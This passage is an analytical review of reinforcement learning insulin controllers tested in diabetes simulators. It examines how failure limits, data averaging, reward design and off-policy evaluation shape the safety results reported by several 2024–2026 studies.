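Even the best of these controllers typically failed within a day. With an average of 6.8 hours, at least 71% of the adult's episodes must have ended within 24 hours, or the average would have been higher. PID's 3.5 hours looks absurd beside Fox and colleagues' result, in which PID failed in 0.12% of ten-day episodes. Both groups used simglucose and tuned PID to the patient. Different meals may account for some of the gap, but most of it must come from the limits. (The basal-bolus rule had a further handicap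 in the 2026 test, because its settings came from the other patient in the group.)

Many people with well-controlled diabetes would fail this test daily. The American Diabetes Association's goals allow almost six hours a day above 180 mg/dL, and the Medtronic 780G users whom Royston and colleagues describe spent slightly longer than that above 180. Most of these users presumably exceed 200 after a meal on most days, although doctors consider the device a success.

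### Calling 201 "death"

The terms researchers use for these limits make the events seem worse than they are. Basu and colleagues call glucose above 200 mg/dL "severe hyperglycaemia", although the clinical band for very high glucose begins at 250. In their reward formula, they also label falling values between 70 and 100 "hypoglycemia", although many healthy people wake up with glucose in that range.

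In *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Gu (2024) use the same limits, taken from earlier work by Basu's group, and call 70 mg/dL or below "hypoglycemic death" and anything above 200 "hyperglycemic death". A value of 70 is still in the target range, and few doctors would worry about a reading of 201 after lunch. Someone who read only the paper's definitions might believe that its controller repeatedly killed its virtual patient.

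Wang and Gu tested their controller in ten episodes on a single simulated patient, adult#009, with whom Fox and colleagues had the most trouble. Glucose was in the target range for 85.62% of the total test time, yet almost every episode ended in "hyperglycemic death" after the patient ate.

Wang and Gu offer two explanations: the largest dose available was too small for a large meal, and the controller had trained on too few large meals because each one ended the episode. The second is a drawback of narrow limits. A controller whose training episodes end at 201 mg/dL never trains on bringing glucose down from 250, which everyone with type 1 diabetes sometimes has to do.

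Basu and colleagues' forecaster has a related blind spot, since its output can only lie between 70 and 200. They also tested a version of it on real sensor data from one man, where it predicted the correct glucose zone 91.31% of the time, but they had first discarded every reading outside those limits. The test therefore can't show whether the forecaster would recognise a dangerous low. Basu and colleagues did take a sensible precaution against such lows by capping the adult dose at 2.5 units per nine-minute step, since large doses could be fatal. The Australian controllers had no such protection. Their output, a number a between −1 and 1, sets the pump's rate in units per minute:

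rate = 5 · e^(4(a − 1))

An output of 0 gives about half a unit of insulin in a five-minute step, but an output of 1 gives 25 units. In a person whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit, 25 units is enough to lower it by 1,000 mg/dL.

### Many mild events or a few grave ones

The studies differ in more than their limits. (Frost and colleagues use yet another pair, 10 and 600.)

| Study | Failure limits, mg/dL | Episode length | Virtual patients | Test episodes per method |
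|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Below 5 | 10 days | 30 | 9,000 |
| Emerson and colleagues | Below 10 or above 1,000 | 10 days | 30 | About 270 |
| Hettiarachchi and colleagues | About 40 and 600 | 1 day | 20 | 30,000 |
| Timms and colleagues | 40 and 600 | 1 day | 20 | 30,000 |
| Wang and Gu | 70 and 200 | Until failure | 1 | 10 |
| Basu and colleagues | 70 and 200 | Until failure | 3 | 300 |

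Setting the failure limits closer to normal glucose makes the failure rate much faster to estimate, because failures occur more often. Basu and colleagues' learned controller produced 300 failures in about 81 simulated days, while Fox and colleagues' transferred controllers produced 20 in 246 simulated years. For N independent failures, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√N as a fraction of the count. Estimating a failure rate to within 10% therefore takes about 384 failures, and the simulated time needed to collect them depends almost entirely on the limits.

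| Controller | Limits, mg/dL | Failures | Simulated time for 384 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues, transferred | Below 5 | 8 per 100 years | About 4,700 years |
| G2P2C, adults | About 40 and 600 | 6 a year | About 65 years |
| Basu and colleagues, adult#006 | 70 and 200 | One every 6.8 hours | About 109 days |

The choice of limits matters most to a team comparing dozens of versions of a controller, because with limits of 40 and 600 mg/dL it would rarely see enough failures to tell any two versions apart.

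The disadvantage of limits at 70 and 200 mg/dL is that they don't separate mild episodes from dangerous ones. Suppose two episodes both end at 69 mg/dL, in a patient whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL for each unit of insulin. In one, a quarter of a unit hasn't acted yet, so glucose would have levelled off at about 59 and the patient might have felt shaky. In the other, five units haven't acted yet, and without sugar the patient would probably have died. The test counts each as one failure because it stops before the difference appears. It would also count a rise to 201 after breakfast as the same kind of failure, since Basu and colleagues don't report low and high endings separately.

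The rate of crossing 70 mg/dL could be used in place of the rate of reaching 5 if the same controllers tended to have the highest rates of both. Fox and colleagues' PID controller with announced meals suggests that this may not hold. It never failed their test, but its patients spent so much time below 70 that a test that ended at 70 would probably have ranked it among the worst.

The limits at 40 and 600 mg/dL are a reasonable compromise. An event at 40 is serious enough to matter to any patient, and the learned controllers tested so far reach these limits often enough to compare. As controllers improve and fail less often, comparing them will require longer simulations. For a controller that failed once in ten years, observing 384 failures would take 3,840 simulated years.

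Researchers don't have to settle on one pair of limits, because a simulator records every glucose value. If they let each episode run past 70 and 200, they could report how many episodes crossed 70, 54, 40 and 10, and do the same on the high side. The frequent crossings would allow precise comparisons between controllers, and the rare ones would show whether the controller that does better at the mild limits also does better at the extreme ones. This would require little more than a few extra columns in a table.

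### What recent papers report

The newer papers discussed here report failures in different ways, and they are too few to show what is usual in the field. Timms and colleagues give a failure rate, and Basu and colleagues give the time to failure. Some earlier studies gave neither. Hettiarachchi and colleagues note that two papers with meals as large as theirs reported no failure rate. One of the two had a time in range of 89.3% in adults, far above G2P2C's 72.7%, but time in range alone doesn't show which controller was safer.

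*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* reports failure rates at limits of 40 and 600 mg/dL for language models trained to imitate a learned controller. It lists its best model with a time in range of 64.33% and a failure rate of 1.48% in adolescents. These figures and the glucose risk scores match G2P2C's exactly, and a note describes the data as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics", so the table is not evidence that a language model would fail as rarely as G2P2C.

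*GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that advises people when to eat or take a bolus. Its main result is a time in range of 85.49% in simulations built from the records of 25 real people.

Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, report time in range, time below range and mean glucose, but not a failure rate. Their controller forecasts the effect of each dose and reduces or rejects doses that look dangerous. The abstract gives a time in range of 87.9%, while the results give 83.75%. Liu and colleagues describe the controller as safe, mainly because its virtual patients spent much less time below 70 mg/dL than those on PID, 8.83% compared with 21.76%. That PID controller was a weak baseline, since patients on the one that Fox and colleagues tuned spent a median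 of about 2% of the time below 70. A figure of 8.83% is also more than two hours a day, over twice what the American Diabetes Association's goal allows. Without a failure rate, or at least the time below 54, a reader can't tell whether patients spent that time at 65 mg/dL or at 35.

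## Frost and colleagues, 2026: early termination as an endpoint of a simulated trial

Frost and colleagues tested learned insulin controllers to find out whether a common way of preparing hospital records makes the controllers dangerous, and whether a researcher who had only the records could tell. Early termination was one of the outcomes they measured.

Hospital staff check glucose at irregular intervals. A nurse may test a patient three times in an hour when something looks wrong, then not again for five hours. Most reinforcement learning methods require one observation and one decision per fixed time step, so researchers usually divide the record into equal windows and average the readings and doses in each, a practice called "binning". Of the 50 medical studies of offline reinforcement learning that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had converted their data to regular intervals. Four-hour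 windows are standard in research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

### What averaging does to a record

Imagine a patient in intensive care who receives insulin through a drip.

| Time | Event | Glucose, mg/dL | Insulin, units per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | Reading | 150 | 3 |
| 10:30 | Reading | 160 | 3 |
| 12:30 | Reading | 140 | 3 |
| 13:50 | Reading | 50 | 3 |
| 14:00 | Nurse stops the drip and gives sugar | | 0 |
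| 14:50 | Reading | 130 | 0 |
| 15:00 | Nurse restarts the drip | | 2 |
| 15:40 | Reading | 160 | 2 |

A researcher now averages this record over four-hour windows that start at 8:00. Each dose needs a glucose value from a different window, because some readings in the same window came after the dose and already reflect its effect. The recommended method pairs the average dose in one window with the average glucose in the window before.

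| Decision at | Average glucose, previous four hours | Average insulin, next four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 155 | 2 |
| 16:00 | 120 | 2 |

The reading of 50 mg/dL is no longer visible in the average of 120, which is close to ideal. The nurse's two changes to the drip now appear as one. Insulin also seems to drop from 3 units an hour to 2 at noon, almost two hours before the low that prompted the change, and glucose then seems to fall from 155 to 120 after the cut. A controller trained on many records like this could learn that giving less insulin lowers glucose.

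To find out how common such reversals are, Frost and colleagues used the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin drips at a Boston hospital. They found 39,342 readings above 180 mg/dL after which staff raised the insulin rate, and 2,049 readings below 70 mg/dL after which staff lowered the rate or stopped the drip. Averaging reverses the order of a reading and the response to it when both fall in the same window. This happened to more than 70% of the pairs with one-hour windows, and to a larger share with longer ones.

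The share is so high because staff react quickly. The median delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. If a response comes d minutes after a reading and windows last w minutes, the reading and the response fall in the same window with probability 1 − d/w, assuming that windows start at arbitrary times. For a delay of 14 minutes, that is 77% with one-hour windows and 94% with four-hour windows; for 8 minutes, it is 87% and 97%. So the responses to low glucose, where speed matters most, are the most likely to be reversed.

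Averaging distorts simulated records in the same way. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026), an earlier version of the same paper, shows a virtual patient who eats and then receives a burst of insulin. After two-hour averaging, the insulin seems to rise before the meal and drop immediately after it.

### The simulated trial

Frost and colleagues used simglucose to test how such records affect a controller. They divided its 30 virtual patients into 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for the final test, with equal numbers of adults, adolescents and children in each group. Unlike in Fox and colleagues' tests, a single controller had to dose patients of all ages that it had not trained on.

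The controller sets the rate of background insulin, from 0 to 0.5 units a minute. Its inputs are the current glucose, the current rate, the time of day and any carbohydrate the patient has eaten since the last decision. After each decision, the rate stays fixed for a random time between 10 and 120 minutes. The highest rate would deliver 60 units over 120 minutes, so one bad decision could be fatal before the next one is made.

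Episodes last 48 hours but end early if glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600 mg/dL, which costs the controller 10,000 points.

To produce records, Frost and colleagues first trained a controller by trial and error. They deliberately kept a version with only 70 to 80% of its best performance, to stand in for a competent but imperfect clinician. This stand-in generated 10 million ten-minute steps of data, or about 190 years. The researchers then prepared the same data in four ways:

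- The unprocessed data keep every decision at its actual time.
- The interpolated data split each decision into ten-minute steps, so a rate that stayed fixed for an hour becomes six separate decisions.
- The other two datasets average everything over two-hour or four-hour windows.

They trained controllers on each dataset with three methods. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded doses. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is one of the methods Emerson and colleagues tested. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) evaluates only doses that appear in the records and favours those that turned out better than expected.

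Frost and colleagues trained 50 controllers for each combination of method and dataset, 600 in all. They tested each controller in 30 episodes with each of the six test patients, for a total of 9,000 episodes per combination. Fox and colleagues ran the same number per method, but their episodes were five times as long. Frost and colleagues also repeated the test with decisions every ten minutes instead of at random times.

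### Returns, time in range and early termination

The return is the total reward over an episode. The table describes how CQL and IQL did on each outcome.

| Training data | Return | Time in range | Early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | Highest, well above the stand-in clinician | Highest, equal to or above the stand-in | Lower than with averaged data |
| Interpolated | Lower (IQL slightly beat the stand-in) | Lower | Tended to be the lowest |
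| Two-hour averages | No better than the stand-in | Lower | Tended to be high |
| Four-hour averages | Lowest, always below the stand-in | Lower | Tended to be high |

Controllers trained on four-hour averages had returns up to 60% below those trained on unprocessed data, on a scale where random dosing scores zero. A test in a lava grid world, like the one in *ROSARL*, gave very similar results.

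Behavioural cloning was the least safe method. When it learned from averaged data, nearly every episode ended early, although the clinician it was copying had done reasonably well. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because many episodes also ended early when it learned from the other datasets.

Frost and colleagues report time in range and early termination as well as the return because a higher return could come from an improvement in either. Only the unprocessed data consistently improved both. The interpolated data tended to produce the fewest early terminations, but their returns and time in range were lower than with unprocessed data. Someone who compared only failure rates would probably prefer interpolation despite these lower results.

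Frost and colleagues suspect that interpolation hurts performance by creating more chances for error. It turns a two-hour infusion into twelve decisions, and a mistake in any of them can put the patient in a situation that the records don't cover, where further mistakes are likely. If each decision had a 1% chance of such a mistake, the chance of at least one over two hours would rise from 1% to 11%. The low rate of early termination doesn't fit this explanation well, because compounding mistakes should sometimes push glucose to an extreme. The controllers might instead have been too cautious with insulin, which would leave glucose somewhat high without ending the episode.

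### How much a failure counts in the return

The reward comes from a glucose risk function with different constants from the one Fox and colleagues used. For a glucose value b in mg/dL:

g(b) = 15.09 · (ln(b)^1.084 − 5.381)²

The controller receives 5.1 − g(b) points at each ten-minute step, and ten times as many when that number is positive. The reward is positive between about 70 and 180 mg/dL and peaks at 51 points near 112. (The preprint by Frost and colleagues has a larger multiplier, equivalent to about 22.8 instead of 15.09. With that version, the reward would turn negative at about 165 mg/dL, which contradicts the range they state.)

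| Glucose held at, mg/dL | Points per step | Points in 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | 51 | 14,700 |
| 170 | 12 | 3,300 |
| 200 | −3 | −750 |
| 300 | −17 | −5,000 |

A controller's score can improve without an improvement in time in range or early termination, although Frost and colleagues say that a better score corresponds to an improvement in one or both. For example, a controller that lowers glucose from a steady 170 to a steady 112 gains about 11,400 points, even though the patient was in range throughout and no episode ended early.

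That gain is larger than the penalty for a failure. Suppose one controller holds glucose at 170 mg/dL for the full 48 hours, and another holds it at 112 until the last hour, then gives an overdose that drops glucose below 10. The second controller loses 10,000 points but still finishes with about 4,200, compared with 3,300 for the first. The return is therefore higher for a controller that gives a fatal overdose than for one that keeps glucose in the target range for two days, and a reader would need the failure rate to notice.

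Because of the penalty, the return and the failure rate aren't independent evidence. If completed episodes earn an average of 5,000 points and failures happen halfway through, each failure lowers the total return by about 12,500 points, which is the penalty plus the 2,500 points the second half would have earned. Ten more failures per 100 episodes would then cut the average return by a quarter. When averaged data lead to both lower returns and more early terminations, part of the drop in returns is due to those terminations.

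The way Frost and colleagues combine the 50 training runs may also hide failures. They use the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This keeps a few odd runs from distorting a comparison between training methods, but those runs can be the ones that matter for safety. If Frost and colleagues summarised early termination this way, 12 of the 50 controllers could fail in every episode and, as long as the other 38 never failed, the result would still be 0%, compared with an ordinary average of 24%.

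### Estimating a controller's value from records

A hospital that wants to evaluate a new controller can't look up what its doses would have done, because the records contain only the doses that staff gave. Researchers therefore estimate the result, often with a method called fitted Q-evaluation. It trains a neural network to predict the total reward that would follow if a patient in a given situation received a given dose and the new controller then chose every later dose:

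value of a dose now = reward until the next decision + value of the controller's next dose

The network starts with arbitrary predictions. For each recorded decision, the program adds the reward that followed to the network's current prediction for the dose the new controller would choose next. It then adjusts the network to bring its prediction for the recorded decision closer to that sum. Over many repetitions, the predictions for earlier decisions come to reflect later rewards. Frost and colleagues used 30,000 rounds of adjustment, then estimated the return for a whole episode by averaging the predictions for the test patients' starting situations.

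Because they also had the simulator, they could compare these estimates with the controllers' actual returns. For IQL and CQL, the estimates were reasonably accurate on unprocessed and interpolated data. On averaged data, they were 1.5 to 3 times better than the actual returns, which made controllers that at best matched the stand-in clinician look much better than the clinician.

The likely reason is that the controller and the evaluation learn from the same distorted records. If less insulin seems to lower glucose in those records, the controller may learn to cut insulin when glucose is high, and fitted Q-evaluation will predict a good result. CQL and IQL are designed to discourage doses that are missing from the records, which doesn't help much here because these doses are in the records with the wrong consequences.

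Frost and colleagues averaged glucose over each window but summed the original rewards, so the data still include the penalty for low glucose. But the network can't link that penalty to a low when the window's average glucose is normal.

Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove this for a single decision. For each possible dose, they calculate a weight:

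weight = chance that the new controller gives the dose / chance that the clinician gave it

When a dataset merges several situations into one entry, it allows an exact evaluation only if those situations have the same weights. For example, the invented patient's afternoon readings of 140, 50, 130 and 160 average 120, so they produce the same entry as another patient's afternoon at a steady 120. If the clinician continued the insulin half the time in each situation, and the new controller would always continue it for the steady patient but never after a low, the weights for continuing are 2 for the steady patient and 0 for the other. We could not then work out how well the new controller would do from entries of "120", however many we had.

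Averaging over shorter windows loses less information. Lee and colleagues took minute-by-minute step counts from an exercise study and checked whether they could still tell from the averaged records if someone had walked fewer than 150 steps in the past 40 minutes. With five-minute windows, the answer was unclear for 6 to 7% of 6,590 time points. With 30-minute windows, it was unclear for 33 to 51%, depending on when the windows started. Adding the 40-minute total to the records settled every case. For glucose, keeping the lowest reading in each window would be a similar fix, but it wouldn't restore the order of events.

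Sun and Tang (2026) found in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best overall performance and stability. This supports moving away from four-hour windows, but their performance figures are also estimates from recorded data and could share some of the same bias.

### Safety claims made without a simulator

Of the 50 studies in the review by Frost and colleagues, 45 evaluated their controllers only on old records, two used a simulator and three reached human trials. Forty of those 45 also put their data into regular intervals. One of the 40, a 2025 study by Desman and colleagues, used one-hour intervals for a controller that manages patients' glucose after heart surgery.

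A favourable estimate from averaged records is weak evidence of safety, because similar estimates in the simulator were up to three times too high. The simulated trial doesn't show that any of these 40 controllers is dangerous. Their data, methods and window lengths vary, and some of the estimates may be accurate. But an ethics committee that saw only the estimate couldn't tell whether it was accurate.

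Fitted Q-evaluation, as Frost and colleagues used it, also estimates the return rather than the failure rate. A researcher could estimate the failure rate by setting the reward to 1 when glucose crosses a limit and 0 otherwise, so that the expected total equals the chance of failure. But hospital records would rarely contain enough such events, because staff usually step in long before glucose reaches 10 mg/dL. The estimate would therefore depend heavily on the network's predictions for situations that almost never appear in the data.

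Frost and colleagues recommend keeping decisions at their actual times and making a small change to the learning method to account for them. The modified method adds up the rewards until the next decision and discounts what follows by the time that has passed. With a discount factor of 0.99 per ten-minute step, a value two hours away is multiplied by 0.99¹², or about 0.89.

### Limits of the trial

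In the simulation, the time until the next decision is random and does not depend on the patient's condition. Real staff act sooner when a patient is in trouble, so the simulation probably produces more failures than a hospital ward would, whatever the training data. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to more complex real settings, and that averaging may do more damage in their simulator because each observation contains so little information. But the simulator could also understate the damage, because on a ward a second test ten minutes after the first is a sign that someone is worried, and averaging would remove that information too.

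The virtual patients receive insulin under the skin, while a drip puts it straight into a vein, where it acts much faster. Insulin pumps also deliver it under the skin, but their sensors take a reading every few minutes, so there is less reason to average the data. The most relevant results for pumps are those with decisions every ten minutes, where unprocessed data again gave the highest returns.

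Frost and colleagues tested only one method of retrospective evaluation. They note in the preprint that medical studies often use importance sampling instead, which gives more weight to recorded decisions that the new controller would also have made. On averaged data, importance sampling could have larger or smaller errors than the method they tested.

The 48-hour episodes leave little time for slow failures to develop. A controller that gives slightly too little insulin might need longer than two days to bring glucose to 600 mg/dL. The rate per episode is also lower than it would be in a ten-day test.

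This test is harder than that of Fox and colleagues because it uses new patients, but it includes only six, two from each age group. Even if a controller would harm 39% of all patients, a random group of six would have a 5% chance of including none of those it would harm.

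## Kwon and colleagues, 2026: controllers that meet safety limits in training and break them on new patients

When a controller does badly on new virtual patients, like the six in Frost and colleagues' trial, the training method may be poor or the patients may respond to insulin differently. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tried to measure the effect of changing the patient. They tested the same controllers, all trained under an explicit safety limit, on the virtual patient used in training and then on others.

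### A budget for harm

Fox and colleagues had to express the danger of extreme glucose as a penalty inside the reward and choose its size themselves. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps a separate account of harm. Each step has a reward r and a cost c, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a budget d:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] while E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

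E stands for the average over everything that varies between training episodes, and γ is the discount.

Kwon and colleagues compared eight algorithms with this goal. PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag train the policy on reward minus λ times cost, raising the weight λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. CPO estimates how each update would change the cost and looks for updates that keep it within the limit. CRPO switches between raising the reward and lowering the cost. The other four (RCPO, FOCOPS, PCPO and CUP) are variations on these ideas.

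The average in the formula depends on how the patient responds to insulin. Suppose a controller trains on someone whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit, and learns to give 2 units at 220 mg/dL to bring it down to 140. In someone whose glucose falls by 80 mg/dL per unit, the same dose brings it down to 60. The rule meets the safety limit only for the first person. Nothing corrects this later, because the penalty and the safety limit are part of the training program. The finished controller is a network with fixed weights and doesn't track the harm it causes.

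### What an average leaves out

Even for the training patient, a controller can meet a limit on average cost and still far exceed it in occasional episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

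Tetteh and Fleming also measured the problem in simulated robots that have to reach a goal without entering hazards. Four of the five algorithms they tested were among the eight that Kwon and colleagues tested. In one task, CPO had a mean cost of 19 against a budget of 25, but the mean over its worst tenth of episodes was 139. The other algorithms had mean costs above the budget.

How much harm an average budget permits also depends on the cost formula. Kwon and colleagues set a budget of 100 points for a one-day training episode. On the low side, leaving out a small term for rapid falls, the cost of a five-minute step at glucose b is

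cost = 0.35 · [3 · (70 − b)/20 + 10 · ((54 − b)/20)²],

where each part counts only when glucose is below its limit of 70 or 54. High glucose has similar terms that start at 180 and 250.

| Glucose held at, mg/dL | Cost per step | Time until the cost reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.53 | 15.9 hours |
| 40 | 3.3 | 2.5 hours |
| 20 | 12.7 | 39 minutes |
| 300 | 2.2 | 3.7 hours |

A controller could therefore keep its patient at 40 mg/dL for two hours every day and stay within the limit (ignoring discounting, which makes the limit looser still). It could also give a fatal overdose without exceeding the limit. If glucose falls from 70 to 10 mg/dL at 2 mg/dL a minute, the fall adds only about 45 points to the total before the episode ends. The reward does discourage this, since it penalises doses predicted to have a harmful effect over the next two hours. Ending an episode early also carries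 a penalty of 2 points per remaining step, which is very small late in the day.

A designer could limit the average harm in the worst episodes instead of in all episodes. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) recommends such limits for treatments with rare but severe side effects, but they don't always work. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the constraints in a robot task with many hazards, the robots achieved little and their worst episodes still far exceeded the safety limit. In two tasks with simulated running robots, several methods brought the worst episodes within the limit without much loss of reward.

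UMass' *Example*, a tutorial on bolus settings for diabetes, describes a test of whether a new range of settings reduces low glucose in an individual patient, compared with the search's starting range. The new range passes only if the evidence shows this with high confidence.

### Training on one patient and testing on nine

Kwon and colleagues built their own simulator on the UVA/Padova equations and adapted the 30 virtual patients from simglucose. They added exercise and daily variation in insulin sensitivity. For type 1 diabetes, they also doubled the speed of carbohydrate absorption and cut insulin sensitivity by a fifth to make glucose harder to control. The simulator also covers type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin. Its three settings are type 1 with a pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without a pump. With three age groups and eight algorithms, that makes 72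 combinations.

In each combination, the controller trained for five million steps, or about 48 simulated years, on one virtual patient, number 01 of its age group. Kwon and colleagues then tested it for seven days on patients 02 to 10 without further training. They repeated the training and testing with three random seeds.

Kwon and colleagues' controllers recommend boluses and meals, as the system by Khamesian and colleagues does, while basal insulin runs at a fixed rate. They also receive the size and timing of the next scheduled meal up to three hours ahead. When the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, the simulator rejects any bolus and always carries out a recommended meal, whereas the patients in most other simulations never eat to correct a low. Because of these differences, a time in range of 80% here doesn't show that a controller is better than Fox and colleagues', which reached 72.7%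 without any warning of meals.

### The drop on new patients

Kwon and colleagues compare the training patient with the new patients only for the three diabetes settings combined. The risk index in the table is an average glucose risk, on a different scale from the one Fox and colleagues use. The risk is zero near 112 mg/dL and about 7.7 at both 70 and 180 mg/dL.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
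|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

PCPO never learned to control glucose. The other seven controllers' time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, or two to three hours a day. All seven had met both of Kwon and colleagues' safety criteria (a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5) on the training patient, but none met either on the new patients. The length of the test can't explain the difference, since the training-patient results also come from seven-day runs.

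The drop may be somewhat smaller than the table shows. The paper's appendix gives results for new patients separately for each of the three diabetes settings. For these seven algorithms, a simple average of those results is up to 3.7 points higher than the combined figure. With those averages, the drop would be 5 to 12 points.

It is less clear how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity. Patient 01 might simply be easier to control than the other nine, in which case even a controller trained on them would score lower. Fox and colleagues had trouble with Adult#009 even though they trained a controller specially for that patient. To separate the two explanations, Kwon and colleagues would have to train controllers on some of the other patients and test each controller on patients it wasn't trained on. They also chose an extreme case by training on one patient, because data from any real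 patient are scarce. A developer with a simulator could train on many virtual patients, as Frost and colleagues did with 18, and the drop might well shrink.

The results also don't directly show that the controllers exceeded their cost budget, because Kwon and colleagues judge the new-patient runs by clinical measures rather than by cost. Whether the result counts as unsafe depends on the measure. All seven controllers still met the American Diabetes Association's goal of more than 70% of the time in range, but the low glucose events, which the paper reports only for new patients, are more worrying.

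### How the safety filter works

Kwon and colleagues' remedy is a filter, or "shield", that checks the controller's recommendations while it is in use. Every five minutes, the controller gives each combination of bolus size and meal size a probability, and the filter changes these probabilities according to the current glucose:

1. Below 60 mg/dL, it strongly favours a rescue meal, for example 15 grams of carbohydrate, and penalises every bolus.
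2. Between 60 and 80, it makes no forecast.
3. At 80 or above, it takes the boluses that the controller considers most likely, pairs each with every meal size, and forecasts glucose for each pair. It penalises pairs with a forecast that dips below 80 or rises above an upper limit set a little under 180.
4. If it finds no danger, it leaves the recommendation alone.

A separate rule discourages all but the two lowest bolus settings whenever glucose is between 70 and 180.

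The penalty lowers the logarithm of a flagged dose's probability by 5, 10 or 15, depending on the algorithm. Suppose the controller gives a dangerous dose a 90% chance and a safe one 10%. A penalty of 5 divides the odds of the dangerous dose by about 148, which cuts its chance to 6%. A penalty of 10 cuts it to 0.04%. The filter makes a flagged dose unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

The only new protection the rescue step adds below 60 mg/dL is the carbohydrate, because the simulator already rejects boluses below 70. When glucose is low, a commercial pump first stops the basal insulin, but the filter can't do this.

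A neural network forecasts glucose up to two hours ahead by producing several candidate curves and adding them together, with weights fitted to some of the patient's earlier readings. This lets it adapt to a new patient without retraining.

The low limit of 80 leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL above 70 for forecasting errors. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the forecast has a probability of 1 − α of never being more than 10 too high over the next two hours, then an action the filter permits has at least that probability of keeping glucose above 70. They chose the margin because it is about twice the forecaster's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL in their main accuracy test. But in another test on unseen data from type 1 patients, the average error was 13 mg/dL in adults, 16 in adolescents and 30 in children, even after the weights had adapted. Errors that large make α large, so the proof gives little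 assurance of safety for children. The proof also covers only one decision at a time, and with 288 decisions a day, even an α of 1% would allow about three a day that lead below 70.

### Why the forecasts stop between 60 and 80

Kwon and colleagues switch off forecasting in this band because small errors there made the filter overreact and repeatedly recommend rescue carbohydrate. The limit of 80 is part of the cause. If glucose is 75, every forecast starts below 80, so the filter would flag every option, including the best one.

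The drawback is that the filter leaves the choice mostly to the controller just when glucose is getting low. If glucose is falling fast, it passes through the band in ten minutes, and the rescue meal follows at 60. But a patient's glucose could stay at 65 for hours without triggering either the forecast or the rescue meal.

The same problem seems to arise when glucose is high, where forecasting stays on. Suppose glucose is 240 after a meal, 2 units would bring it to 140, and 6 units would bring it to 20. Both forecasts start above the upper limit, so both doses count as breaking it. As the appendix describes the rule, a dose receives one fixed penalty whether its forecast goes too high, too low or both, so the filter would penalise the fatal 6-unit dose no more than the correct 2-unit dose. The program may handle this case differently. If it doesn't, the filter is weakest against repeated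 corrections for high glucose, one of the main dangers it is supposed to prevent.

### Type 1 results with and without the filter

The abstract reports gains of 13 to 14 percentage points in time in range for strong algorithms such as PPO-Lag and CPO. Those gains come from type 2 patients with a pump. In type 1 diabetes, the main results show gains of 8.1 points for PPO-Lag and 4.7 for CPO. Kwon and colleagues report an average type 1 gain of 6.08 points, which is roughly the average without CUP and PCPO, the two algorithms that didn't improve. The average across all eight algorithms is 4.5 points.

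The appendix has slightly different figures for time in range and also covers low and high glucose events. All the figures are for new type 1 patients, first without the filter and then with it.

| Algorithm | Time in range | Risk index | Low events | High events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 81.7% → 86.9% | 4.8 → 3.2 | 12.4% → 5.5% | 0.3% → 0.2% |
| CUP | 74.4% → 74.9% | 7.0 → 6.8 | 11.3% → 10.2% | 5.4% → 5.7% |
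| FOCOPS | 81.1% → 84.0% | 5.2 → 4.3 | 7.8% → 6.0% | 3.1% → 1.6% |
| CRPO | 77.1% → 85.2% | 5.8 → 3.6 | 13.1% → 10.3% | 2.9% → 0.3% |
| PPO-Lag | 78.7% → 85.8% | 5.5 → 3.9 | 13.3% → 4.0% | 2.0% → 2.4% |
| RCPO | 80.6% → 87.8% | 5.4 → 3.1 | 11.9% → 8.5% | 2.1% → 0.1% |
| TRPO-Lag | 78.2% → 83.8% | 5.7 → 4.5 | 13.4% → 6.1% | 2.1% → 2.7% |
| PCPO | 34.6% → 34.9% | 21.3 → 21.0 | 7.6% → 6.2% | 36.7% → 36.9% |

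Low events became rarer with all eight algorithms, and with PPO-Lag they fell by more than two thirds. High events rose with four of them, by at most half a point, which is less than the variation between training runs. The fall in low events with CUP, CRPO and FOCOPS is also within that variation.

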